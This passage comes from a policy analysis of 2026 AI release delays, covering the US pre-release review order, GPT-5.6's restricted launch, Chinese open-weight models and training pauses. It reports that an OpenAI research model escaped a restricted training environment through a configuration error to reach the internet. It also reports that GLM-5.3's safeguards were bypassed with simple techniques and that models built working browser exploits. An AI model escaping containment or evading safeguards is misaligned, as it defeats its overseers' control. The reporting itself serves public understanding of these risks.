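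By a rough calculation, if the suspension cost $229 million, it was worth it on security grounds only if it lowered the chance of a $10 billion attack by at least 2.3 percentage points. That seems unlikely because the same abilities were on sale elsewhere, although officials may have known of undisclosed threats. Anthropic's lost sales are also only a rough guide to the cost to society.

The government probably gained more from the settlement than from the time Fable 5 spent offline. It obtained early access to future models, faster warnings about jailbreaks and a promise of joint research. It might have got much of this without a shutdown, because Anthropic had already let officials test the model, and a person close to the company told Reuters that the officials had approved its release. The shutdown added a credible threat. Kessler told the House committee in July that companies now knew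 BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not voluntarily submit their models for review before release. These reviews fall under an executive order that President Trump had signed ten days before the shutdown.

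## GPT-5.6 and the US government's pre-release review

That order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. Officials had not yet worked out how these reviews would operate when they asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Most customers got the model 13 days later than OpenAI had planned.

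### What the order provides

The order applies to "covered frontier models", which are defined solely by their skill in cybersecurity. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had 60 days to develop classified tests of that skill and set a threshold. The NSA director decides which models exceed it, after consulting other officials. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

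A participating developer can ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose trusted partners to get the model early. Under the order, the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as coming before public release. The order doesn't limit how long the partners can have the model before the public does, so the public could wait much longer than 30 days.

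The order does not settle who carries out the tests. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, had been testing models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. Yet the order never mentions CAISI, an absence that Ilona Cohen, the chief legal officer of the security company HackerOne, called "hard to ignore." Axios' *AI+ Government* reports that officials told CAISI to take down an announcement of new testing agreements while the White House was working on the order.

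Officials also gain no new power if they find a problem. Developers don't have to fix anything or wait for an answer, and the order rules out using it to create a compulsory licence. The government can ask for changes or turn to another law, as it did ten days later when it used export controls against Claude Fable 5.

A separate part of the order gave the Treasury 30 days to set up a clearinghouse through which agencies and companies coordinate searches for software flaws and distribute patches. This could help defenders more than the review does, since open-source maintainers already knew of far more flaws than they could fix.

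### How 90 days became 30

In May, the administration had drafted a nearly identical order with a review of up to 90 days. Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reproduces the draft in full. Trump was due to sign the order on May 21. According to Lawfare, the White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some invited executives were already flying to Washington.

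David Sacks, the White House adviser, had taken the industry's objections to Trump. According to a report relayed by Gizmodo, he argued that companies were already cooperating, that a federal review could slow innovation and help China, and that a voluntary process might later become compulsory. The Washington Post reported that Elon Musk of SpaceX and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had also called Trump to object. Musk denied it, and Meta said Zuckerberg had spoken to Trump only after the cancellation, according to an Agence France-Presse article in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper.

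The same article cites reports that technology companies had pushed for a review of just 14 days. But the industry was divided, and OpenAI supported the order, according to Semafor. More than 60 conservative leaders also urged Trump to sign it, including his longtime ally Steve Bannon.

Less than two weeks later, senior aides persuaded Trump to approve a version that changed little except to shorten the review (*This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*). Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) credits Sacks with shortening the review to 30 days and keeping it voluntary. It also reports that Sacks and Ryan Baasch, a White House economic adviser, pushed for the clause against compulsory licensing. The May draft already contained that clause word for word, so Trump's change of mind mostly concerned the review's length.

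The table shows how much each length of delay could cost a developer with Anthropic's second-quarter sales. It uses the same assumptions as the earlier estimates, including that the new model raises sales by 10%.

| Longest review | Who wanted it | Developer's lost sales | Cloud providers' lost fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | Technology companies, reportedly | $178 million | $14 million |
| 30 days | Sacks, and the signed order | $381 million | $29 million |
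| 90 days | The May draft | $1.1 billion | $88 million |

The loss is smaller if the review overlaps with work the developer would do anyway. OpenAI, for example, spent several weeks testing GPT-5.6's safeguards before launch, and officials could have tested the model at the same time. MLex's *White House advisor Sacks calls 30-day review period 'game changer'* (2026) reports that Sacks praised the change to 30 days because developers could now take part without delaying their releases. In August, however, officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the version they would sell, according to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). Testing a nearly finished model gives more accurate results but leaves the developer with less to do while it waits.

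### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI planned to release GPT-5.6 to all customers on June 26. Two days earlier, chief executive Sam Altman told staff that the government wanted the company to start with a short list of trusted partners and would be "approving access customer by customer", according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). The request came out of talks with two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology. The US government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model ahead of its launch.

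*OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that roughly 20 customers had approval when the preview began and that OpenAI named none of them. They could use the model through OpenAI's programming interface and its coding tool, Codex, but not in ChatGPT. CAISI ran more tests, although it had no role in the order, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI made the model generally available on July 9.

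Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported that the government had given OpenAI a "green light", but a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release a model. The official's reply accurately describes the order. But refusing would have been very risky for OpenAI, because it was negotiating with an administration that had just forced a competitor's model off the market.

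In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected to making this kind of process permanent because it kept the best tools from businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad, but accepted the limits as the surest way to a wide release within weeks. Altman sounded more content on the day of the general release, when he told CNBC that government testing was good as long as it was "understandable, fair and quick" (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*).

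The preview covered three models, and the case for delay was stronger for some than for others. Terra, the middle model, cost half as much as GPT-5.5, which anyone could already buy, and performed about as well. Withholding Terra probably denied attackers very little, while customers kept paying the higher price for similar work.

Sol, the strongest model, was a more plausible danger. On one test of building exploits, it did nearly as well as Claude Mythos Preview while producing only about a third as much text. In OpenAI's tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some components of an attack but did not build a complete attack on its own. OpenAI judged that Sol was below the "critical" level of cyber risk in its own safety rules, but admitted that such tests cannot cover every way of using a model.

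Even Sol had a publicly available substitute for the last eight days of its preview. Anthropic's Fable 5 went back on sale on July 1, and some testers thought it had greater raw intelligence than Sol, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). Its return gave OpenAI's customers a reason to try Anthropic's model that week and gave attackers less reason to want Sol.

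Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks but did not describe them, so outsiders cannot judge how much safer the delay made GPT-5.6. The delay was also too short to help defenders much. In Commey's model, a 13-day head start gives even fast defenders only about a 13% chance of finishing their repairs before attackers get the AI model or a substitute. If all 20 organisations were fast defenders, about two or three would be expected to finish in time, but nobody outside the process knows how many of them were defenders.

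### An unpublished framework

Officials finished the voluntary framework by their August 1 deadline and showed it to selected companies three days later, but did not publish it. The order classifies the tests and the threshold, but not the framework itself. An official told Axios that the White House had no obligation to broadcast everything unclassified (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

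Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people who attended the briefings and spoke to Axios. It covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, but neither condition is clearly defined. Various officials take part in the review instead of a single office. During the 30 days, the models stay in high-security storage with detailed logs of who opens them, and employees have limited access. If that limit applies to a developer's own engineers, it adds a burden not mentioned in the order. Anthropic's staff, for instance, had been using an early version of Mythos Preview for six weeks before it was announced.

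Open-weight models are exempt, which is hard to defend on security grounds. A check before release would matter most for these models because nobody can recall them.

According to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight*, Sacks said the order applied only to a large jump in hacking ability, such as Mythos, and not to a routine update, such as the one from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8. The order's text contains no such limit. A small developer that has not been told the threshold cannot easily tell whether its next model qualifies, and Fortune (2026) reports that smaller laboratories were unhappy about the secrecy. Semafor noted that companies left out of the briefings might have to decide whether to join a scheme they had not seen.

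### Arguments for and against review

The best argument for a government review is that officials can test things a developer cannot. HSF Kramer, a law firm, cites a Reuters report that Mythos found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems. Only the government can search those systems, and 30 days with a new model gives it a head start on repairing them. A review also checks developers, who earn nothing from a model until they release it and may underrate its dangers. Altman called the government's technical abilities "impressive", although he had an incentive to praise them.

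In May, Sacks argued that official approval would solve "a problem that didn't really exist", because companies were already keeping Mythos-like models from the public. That argument became much weaker once Anthropic began selling Fable 5 in June.

Lawyers have mostly questioned whether the review is voluntary. HSF Kramer describes it as voluntary on its face but backed by the threat of sudden export controls. An article on the legal site Mondaq suggests that a developer who stays out risks harm to its reputation and closer scrutiny, so taking part may be nearly compulsory in practice. Just Security, a journal of national security law, argues that the administration could not lawfully impose a permit system without authority from Congress, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. Commerce relied on export law when it acted against Fable 5, which avoided a direct test of that argument.

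Critics on both left and right fear political misuse. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a model temporarily, but objects to doing so in secret, without rules from Congress or review by courts. On the right, the James Madison Institute warns that any checkpoint built today will become a political tool for later administrations. It prefers a proposal by Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier, under which developers would give CAISI access to models with new abilities a few weeks before release. This would keep the testing but drop the approval of customers.

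Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned during the GPT-5.6 preview that limiting releases this way could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad. Thirteen days is too short to do much of either, so the risk depends on whether long reviews become routine.

Lawyers advise businesses that only use the models to plan for interruptions. Hayes, Jolson and colleagues call the possible wait a new dependency risk in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) suggests that developers consider whether their release plans should allow for up to 30 days of government access. A company that knows about a 30-day wait can work around it fairly easily. GPT-5.6's customers had no release date to plan around, because OpenAI could not announce one when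 the preview began.

### Three ways to limit a delay

A government can make the wait more or less predictable by deciding when a developer may release a model without a reply. The three designs below differ mainly in who suffers if officials are slow.

| Design | Who bears the cost of a slow answer | Predictability for cloud customers | Likely abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed clock | The public, if tests are unfinished | High | Submitting unfinished models, restarting the clock |
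| Approval of each customer | The developer and everyone still waiting | Low | Favouring some customers over others |
| Release unless the government objects | The public, if officials miss a danger | High, unless there is an objection | Objecting to gain time or to punish a company |

With a fixed review period, the developer can release its model when the period ends, whatever the reviewers have found. The order's 30-day period nominally works this way. A bank that buys the model through a cloud provider can plan its work around the end date, and the provider can have computers ready. However, a harmless model may wait as long as a dangerous one unless officials agree to finish early. Both sides can also cheat. A developer might submit a rough version to start the period and then change the model, while officials might treat every change as a new model and restart the period.

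Approving customers one at a time lets the government give defenders access first, which a fixed delay does not. But at a rate of 20 customers every two weeks, approving 1,000 businesses would take nearly two years. A cloud provider could not tell a customer when it would be approved, and a foreign customer might never be approved.

This design is also the easiest to abuse, because officials can grant or withhold each approval as a favour. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained of "appointees in Washington deciding who's in and who's out". The Center for American Progress imagines an administration secretly giving a new model to the Republican National Committee before an election but not to the Democratic National Committee. Commercial favouritism is a more ordinary danger, since an approved insurance company, for example, could use the better model months before its competitors.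 Large companies with lobbyists in Washington would be best placed to get approval.

A rule that lets companies release a model unless the government objects would resemble the US rule for early trials of new drugs. A company applies to the Food and Drug Administration and may begin the trial after 30 days unless the agency orders a hold. For AI, suppose the notice period is 14 days and one model in ten draws an objection that adds 60 days. The average wait would be 20 days, but customers would wait only 14 days for nine of every ten models.

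Officials who are short of time might object routinely to get more of it. The Center for American Progress also raises the possibility that they might block one company while letting a favoured competitor through. Requiring each objection to have written reasons, an expiry date and a right of appeal would make both harder. Developers could abuse the process too, by holding back awkward test results until the notice period was nearly over.

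In practice, the United States has mixed all three. The order sets a 30-day period, officials approved GPT-5.6's customers one by one, and the Commerce Department can still object through export controls with no deadline. Cloud customers therefore cannot rely on the 30-day period. Allowing release unless the government objects, and giving defenders early access during the notice period, would preserve most of the security benefit at a more predictable cost. But this would work only if officials gave up other ways of stopping a model, and only Congress could firmly bind them to that.

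### The September accord and its deadlines

The administration's next step dealt with how companies manage their models, not when they release them. On September 29, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

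The accord had no dates until December 3, when the companies met a White House task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Each company agreed to form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor by December 31. Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that the companies face no penalty for missing that date. Minimum standards for oversight are due by January 31, 2027, according to *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), an article from the Russian state news outlet Sputnik that cites the White House. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies also set January dates for board reviews.

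On this schedule, companies will hire auditors a month before the standards are due. They will also choose their own auditors, which gives an auditor who wants to keep the contract a reason to be lenient. Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, sees a loophole in the accord's audits and asks who will audit the auditors (Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*). Schellman sells accredited audits of this kind, so it would gain from stricter rules about who can do them.

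These measures add to the pre-release review without shortening or replacing it. An auditor examines how a company monitors its models over time, while the review examines one new model before launch. The December deadlines don't change the 30 days or limit the government's use of export controls. Audits could shorten later reviews if officials accepted the results instead of repeating the tests, but they could delay launches if a company's board insisted on seeing an audit before each one. An audit could have saved time for GPT-5.6 only if the auditor had already tested Sol to a standard that CAISI trusted.

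## Chinese models as substitutes for withheld ones

A US review or suspension does not bind developers in other countries. While American officials examine a model, Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Z.ai keep training their own, and they often publish the weights. How much protection a US delay can give therefore depends on how far the best open-weight models trail the closed ones.

### How far behind the open models are

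Researchers usually measure the gap in time. They take an open-weight model's test score and look up when a closed model first reached it.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between open-weight and closed models with an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that puts old and new models on one scale of general ability. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model in early December 2026, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on September 1, 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4. By December 3 the gap had grown to 93 days, or about three months, because no open-weight model had done better than Kimi. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

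Epoch AI found a longer gap in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported in October that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 led the open-weight models on Epoch AI's security index, matching the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported its own summer tests in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* An earlier Z.ai model, GLM-5.2, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it, on 70 short security tasks. On The Last Ones, the simulated company network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. In 2025 the institute had measured gaps of six to ten months. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, took the July result as a sign that the gap was shrinking, but the gap has since held roughly steady. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably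 to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the two models on three new and better-protected networks. Moonshot published Kimi's weights in November, about five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June.

| Source | Open-weight model | Ability tested | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Short security tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Attacks on simulated networks | Nearly 7 months |
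| Barry, October | GLM-5.3 | Security, many tests combined | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 2 months at release, 3 by December |
| AISI, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Attacks on simulated networks | About 5 months |

### Why three months and seven months can both be right

Some of the difference comes from timing. Barry's comparison was published before the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. It also seems to measure the gap from October, since Mantell and Stewart (2026), describing the same result in *The Epoch Brief*, say that today's best open model matches closed models from six to seven months ago. Z.ai had published GLM-5.3's weights in late August, and the gap measured from then would be about five months, in line with the British results.

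The two indexes also cover different abilities. A general index averages many skills, so a model can match a withheld model's average while being weak at the skill that prompted the delay. However, open models are not always furthest behind in security. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to a model from December 2025 but similar in security to a model from February 2026, so its tests showed a shorter lag in security than overall.

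The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train a model on questions like those in a public test, which raises its score more than its usefulness.

For a security delay, the relevant gap is the time between the withheld model becoming able to do the dangerous task and an open-weight model becoming able to do it as well. The security measurements come closest to this gap, particularly tests of long attacks and exploit building. Raschka's three-month figure is a better guide to the commercial cost of waiting, because most customers are paying for general ability.

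All of these measurements start slightly too late. Raschka compares open models only with closed models on public sale, and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. For Claude Mythos Preview, the dates are known. Anthropic's staff began using an early version in February, and the company announced the model on April 7. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes GLM-5.3 as an open model that is similarly strong at building complete attacks. That makes the gap about 20 weeks from the announcement, and longer from February. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has an interest in showing that its own caution gave defenders more time.

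### Kimi K3 and its successor

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, at first only through hosted access, and planned to publish the weights by July 27. The British and American testing bodies, UK AISI and CAISI, examined the model together and published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on July 23, four days before the planned date.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best US models |
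|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached on The Last Ones, of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Exploits that gave full control, of 41 flaws | Not reported | 0 | 20 on average |

Kimi K3 also took over the whole simulated network once in ten attempts, which no model had managed before April. One success in ten is consistent with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%. The exploit results are clearer. All 41 flaws were in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from websites, and Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code there. Anthropic had held back Mythos Preview because of its skill at building exploits, so Kimi K3 was a poor substitute for it in July, although Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind the closed models on Raschka's general index.

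The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weakness. That would make sense if Moonshot trained the model on answers from hosted American models, whose safeguards block many of the answers that would teach it to build exploits. Withholding a model, or guarding it well, would then slow the development of substitutes as well as attackers. But Z.ai, which announced GLM-5.3 within a month of Kimi K3, used a different method. It trained the model on security tasks in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 trailed only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at building exploits.

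Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in the same two steps, with hosted access in October and the weights in November. Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5 on the British institute's networks, though neither model completed the hardest network.

Anyone can download these models, but few people own a computer that can run the larger ones. *Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities Are Real* (Park, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte each, they would fill 1.4 terabytes and require at least 18 Nvidia H100 chips. A company, a university or a well-funded criminal group can rent that many. GLM-5.3 is more practical for a small team, legitimate or criminal. The DeepLearning.AI article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that it has 320 billion parameters, which would fit on about three H100s.

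### What defenders and attackers gain

A hospital or bank that runs a model on its own machines can search its software for flaws without sending the code to anyone. It can also show the model real attack commands, as Hugging Face did with GLM-5.2 after the July intrusion into its systems. Project Glasswing mostly left out small security teams and open-source developers. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to the restricted access to Mythos, arguing that these groups should have such tools too.

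Attackers gain the same privacy, and they can remove the model's safeguards. They would have little need to do this with Kimi K3, because its safeguards did not stop the testers from attempting attacks. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against Claude. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that a good model that criminals can use privately could change their work more than a better model they cannot get. Saxe writes that no single task holds up most criminal groups, so they benefit from an assistant that helps with all the stages of a break-in.

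Epoch AI researchers tested one of those stages in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026). GLM-5.3 read security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to Firefox users. It worked out what flaws they repaired and built attacks that could read files on the computer of anyone who visited a malicious web page. It did this for six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. An attacker would still have to get victims to visit the page.

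### Whether restrictions move customers

A shutdown like Fable 5's could push customers towards Chinese models for fear of losing American ones. But they also had other reasons to switch, most obviously price. The British institute paid $15.17 a task for Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2 on tasks that both models always solved. The older Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, cost $0.28.

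*My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), an article in AI researcher Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, predicts that open models will win a growing share of repetitive automated work, because tasks like sorting invoices do not require the best model. An earlier Interconnects article observed that many people still pay for the most capable closed models because these keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. By that reasoning, delaying a frontier model puts the most valuable sales at risk only if an open model can already do the new task.

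It is especially hard to tell whether businesses that moved to Chinese models in the summer of 2026 were worried about Washington or attracted by a good, cheaper product, because both reasons arose at almost the same time. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 within about a week of the order against Fable 5. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), GLM-5.2 rivalled Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at roughly half the running cost. Kimi K3 followed in July.

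Usage figures from OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many companies' models through one account, cannot settle this question. Its customers are the ones who can switch models most easily, often by changing a line of code. The figures leave out what a bank buys directly from Anthropic or through Amazon's marketplace, and what anyone runs on their own machines. Counting tokens also overstates the commercial importance of cheap models. If Chinese models handled half the tokens at a third of the price of other models, they would receive a quarter of the money.

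Customers who fear losing access should behave differently from those who want to save money. They would want weights they can keep, and might choose an American open model such as Ergo even though it lags further behind. They might also keep using Claude every day and pay an engineer to have a second model ready, which would barely show up in usage counts. A customer looking for savings would more likely use a Chinese company's own hosted service, which is cheap and convenient, though the company or its government could also switch it off.

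### Beijing's own limits

In mid-2026, Chinese officials reportedly discussed curbing foreign access to the country's top models, and on October 16 the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft controls would apply to deploying a restricted model overseas, but not to foreigners' use of it through a website, app or programming interface. The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and simplifies licensing for open-source exports. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

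The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Limits on deployment abroad would also make it harder for foreign competitors to obtain unpublished Chinese models. The abandoned US control on closed weights would have protected American models in a similar way.

Chinese developers would lose some business under the draft, mainly contracts to install closed models in foreign customers' data centres, but they could continue ordinary hosted sales. They would lose far more if Beijing dropped the favourable treatment of open releases. A foreign company that does not want to send its data to China can still use a Chinese model if it can download the weights, and nobody can take those weights back.

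The same treatment makes the draft less protective against misuse, much as the exemption for open-weight models weakens the US review. The effect of the simplified licences depends largely on how quickly officials approve them. If approval took a few days, the licences would change little. If it took two months, China would have its own release delay, and an American developer holding back a model would have two more months before an open substitute appeared.

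### When a rival's release defeats the case for delay

Opponents of a delay often argue that a rival will release a model with the same ability anyway. This argument is strong against the suspension of Fable 5, because other models could already find the flaws described in Amazon's report. It is also strong against any delay that keeps a model from defenders as well as attackers.

The availability of Chinese models is a much weaker argument against the delay of Mythos Preview. Anthropic's nine-week delay ended about 11 weeks before Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, and Mozilla had released its fixes well before then. GPT-5.5 went on sale in April, but OpenAI hosted it, so an attacker had to get past its safeguards and risk losing the account.

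To estimate roughly how useful such a gap is, suppose defenders get the withheld model on the first day and an equally capable open-weight model appears on a fixed date. The table uses the same two speeds as the earlier calculations, with fast defenders taking three months on average and slow ones a year.

| Time until an open substitute | Fast defenders who finish first | Slow defenders who finish first |
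|---|---|---|
| 64 days | 50% | 16% |
| 20 weeks | 79% | 32% |
| 6.5 months | 89% | 42% |

Even the shortest gap helps half of the fast defenders, but the longest still leaves most of the slow ones exposed, and these include many open-source projects and hospitals. Given the Firefox experiment, defenders should count as finished only when users have also installed the patch. A developer that gives defenders early access would do well to plan for when an open substitute will arrive, and press them to get patches installed before then.

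Lambert has questioned whether the Mythos delay prevented much harm. In early autumn he wrote that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had become an open-weight model in April, because GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month with little visible damage. He revisited this view in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), after a run of critical flaws in widely used software that people called "Black October". He largely stood by it, though nervously, and doubted that "fine" was the right word for an expensive and turbulent period of repair.

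The quiet weeks after GLM-5.3's release are weak evidence about what would have happened if the same model had been available in April. By September, Glasswing's partners had spent five months searching for flaws, and Mozilla and other large companies had repaired many of theirs. An attacker in April would have faced the unrepaired software. The October disclosures are equally hard to interpret, because defenders searching with better models also produce a surge of newly reported flaws.

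A rival's release date can also change. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because of the security risk and gave selected security partners access in the meantime. That gave defenders only a short head start, but Z.ai's business depends on openness and it was under no US order to wait.

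## Anthropic's six-week delay and calls for a power to pause

Anthropic also acted without an order when it announced its latest delay on November 30, 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), its chief executive wrote that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks. He also proposed a federal law that could make every American developer wait.

### What Anthropic delayed

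News reports disagreed about whether Anthropic had postponed training or release. The Associated Press reported a delay in training (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). CNN reported a pause in releases (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Johnson (2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*) reported a six-week delay in releasing a finished model.

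Amodei wrote in his essay that Anthropic "delayed the pretraining of our next model by at least six weeks," a passage quoted in the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Elsewhere in the essay, he disclosed that Anthropic had also paused some releases and limited its own staff's use of one model. CNN was therefore right that there was a release pause, but the six weeks apply only to pretraining.

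| What Anthropic held back | What ends the wait | Who goes without |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training of its next model | Enough progress on safety and security, in January 2027 at the earliest | Nobody yet |
| General release of new frontier models | Better classifiers for blocking misuse | Customers |
| Full internal use of one frontier model | More testing, stronger monitoring and controls | Anthropic's staff |

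### How Anthropic plans to use the time

The training delay was meant to allow more work on alignment and on guarding the weights. Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted it. Nobody can steal weights before training produces them, so a company that improves its security before training protects the model from the start.

Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It had already moved dozens in recent months. To make theft harder, it is also replacing other companies' software in its systems with its own code, according to *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026). Moving so many people could slow the company's progress for much longer than six weeks.

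Amodei wrote that the delay will grow "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January." Anthropic therefore both sets the standard and judges whether it has met it. Outside evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture now have access to its models much as employees do, and they could tell the public whether the progress was real. In September, Amodei compared such evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. The evaluators' role at Anthropic is to check and report, so the company still decides when to resume training.

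One LessWrong reader asked whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pre-training one generation of models and been about to use its computing power for post-training anyway. Rojas reports that smaller research projects have continued. Amodei expects them to make up some of the lost time, "but far from all" of it.

If Anthropic also releases its next model six weeks late, and that model would have raised sales by 10%, the delay will cost the company about $770 million at its third-quarter rate of sales. The loss will not begin until the date the model would otherwise have gone on sale.

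### How investors and rivals reacted

Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. At the public offering's $1.5 trillion valuation, that is a gain of about $105 billion, more than 100 times the sales at stake. The delay may not have caused the rise, since rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had used AI to find ways to defeat encryption, which the company has not confirmed. But investors did not see a six-week delay as a serious loss.

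The cloud providers had little reason to object, because Anthropic owes them minimum payments whether or not it is training a model. Amazon's stake of about 14.7% would have gained roughly $15 billion on paper as Anthropic's shares rose.

OpenAI responded within hours with *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each new threshold of ability. According to Deutscher, Altman and Brockman also wrote that OpenAI had taken a step similar to Anthropic's with its own next flagship model.

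Critics of Anthropic had been asking for much more than a six-week delay. On the day its shares began trading, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters, calling for a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build more capable successors. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports an independent group's finding that the company was developing AI twice as fast as in the previous year. If a new generation took 12 months then and six now, the delay would extend that to about seven and a half months, still much faster than before.

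### OpenAI's pause in September

OpenAI had already stopped some of its training that autumn, reportedly for 11 days. One of its research models escaped from a restricted training environment on September 20, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the model had used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and that training resumed on October 1. The pause lasted 11 days if OpenAI stopped training on the day of the escape, and less if it stopped later.

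OpenAI paused training in response to an incident, whereas Anthropic says its delay was not a response to one. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning, a kind of post-training in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. Anthropic, by contrast, postponed pre-training. OpenAI had also stopped using its most advanced models internally.

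OpenAI's pause did produce some results that outsiders can check. The company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, then fixed the flaws they found. One flaw, in a data compression tool called Brotli that much of the world's web software uses, could have let an attacker run code on other people's machines. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying mistake in February without realising that it was dangerous, but had not released a new version. They released one after OpenAI told them, so the pause also helped defenders outside the company it was meant to protect.

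### Why a company might wait alone

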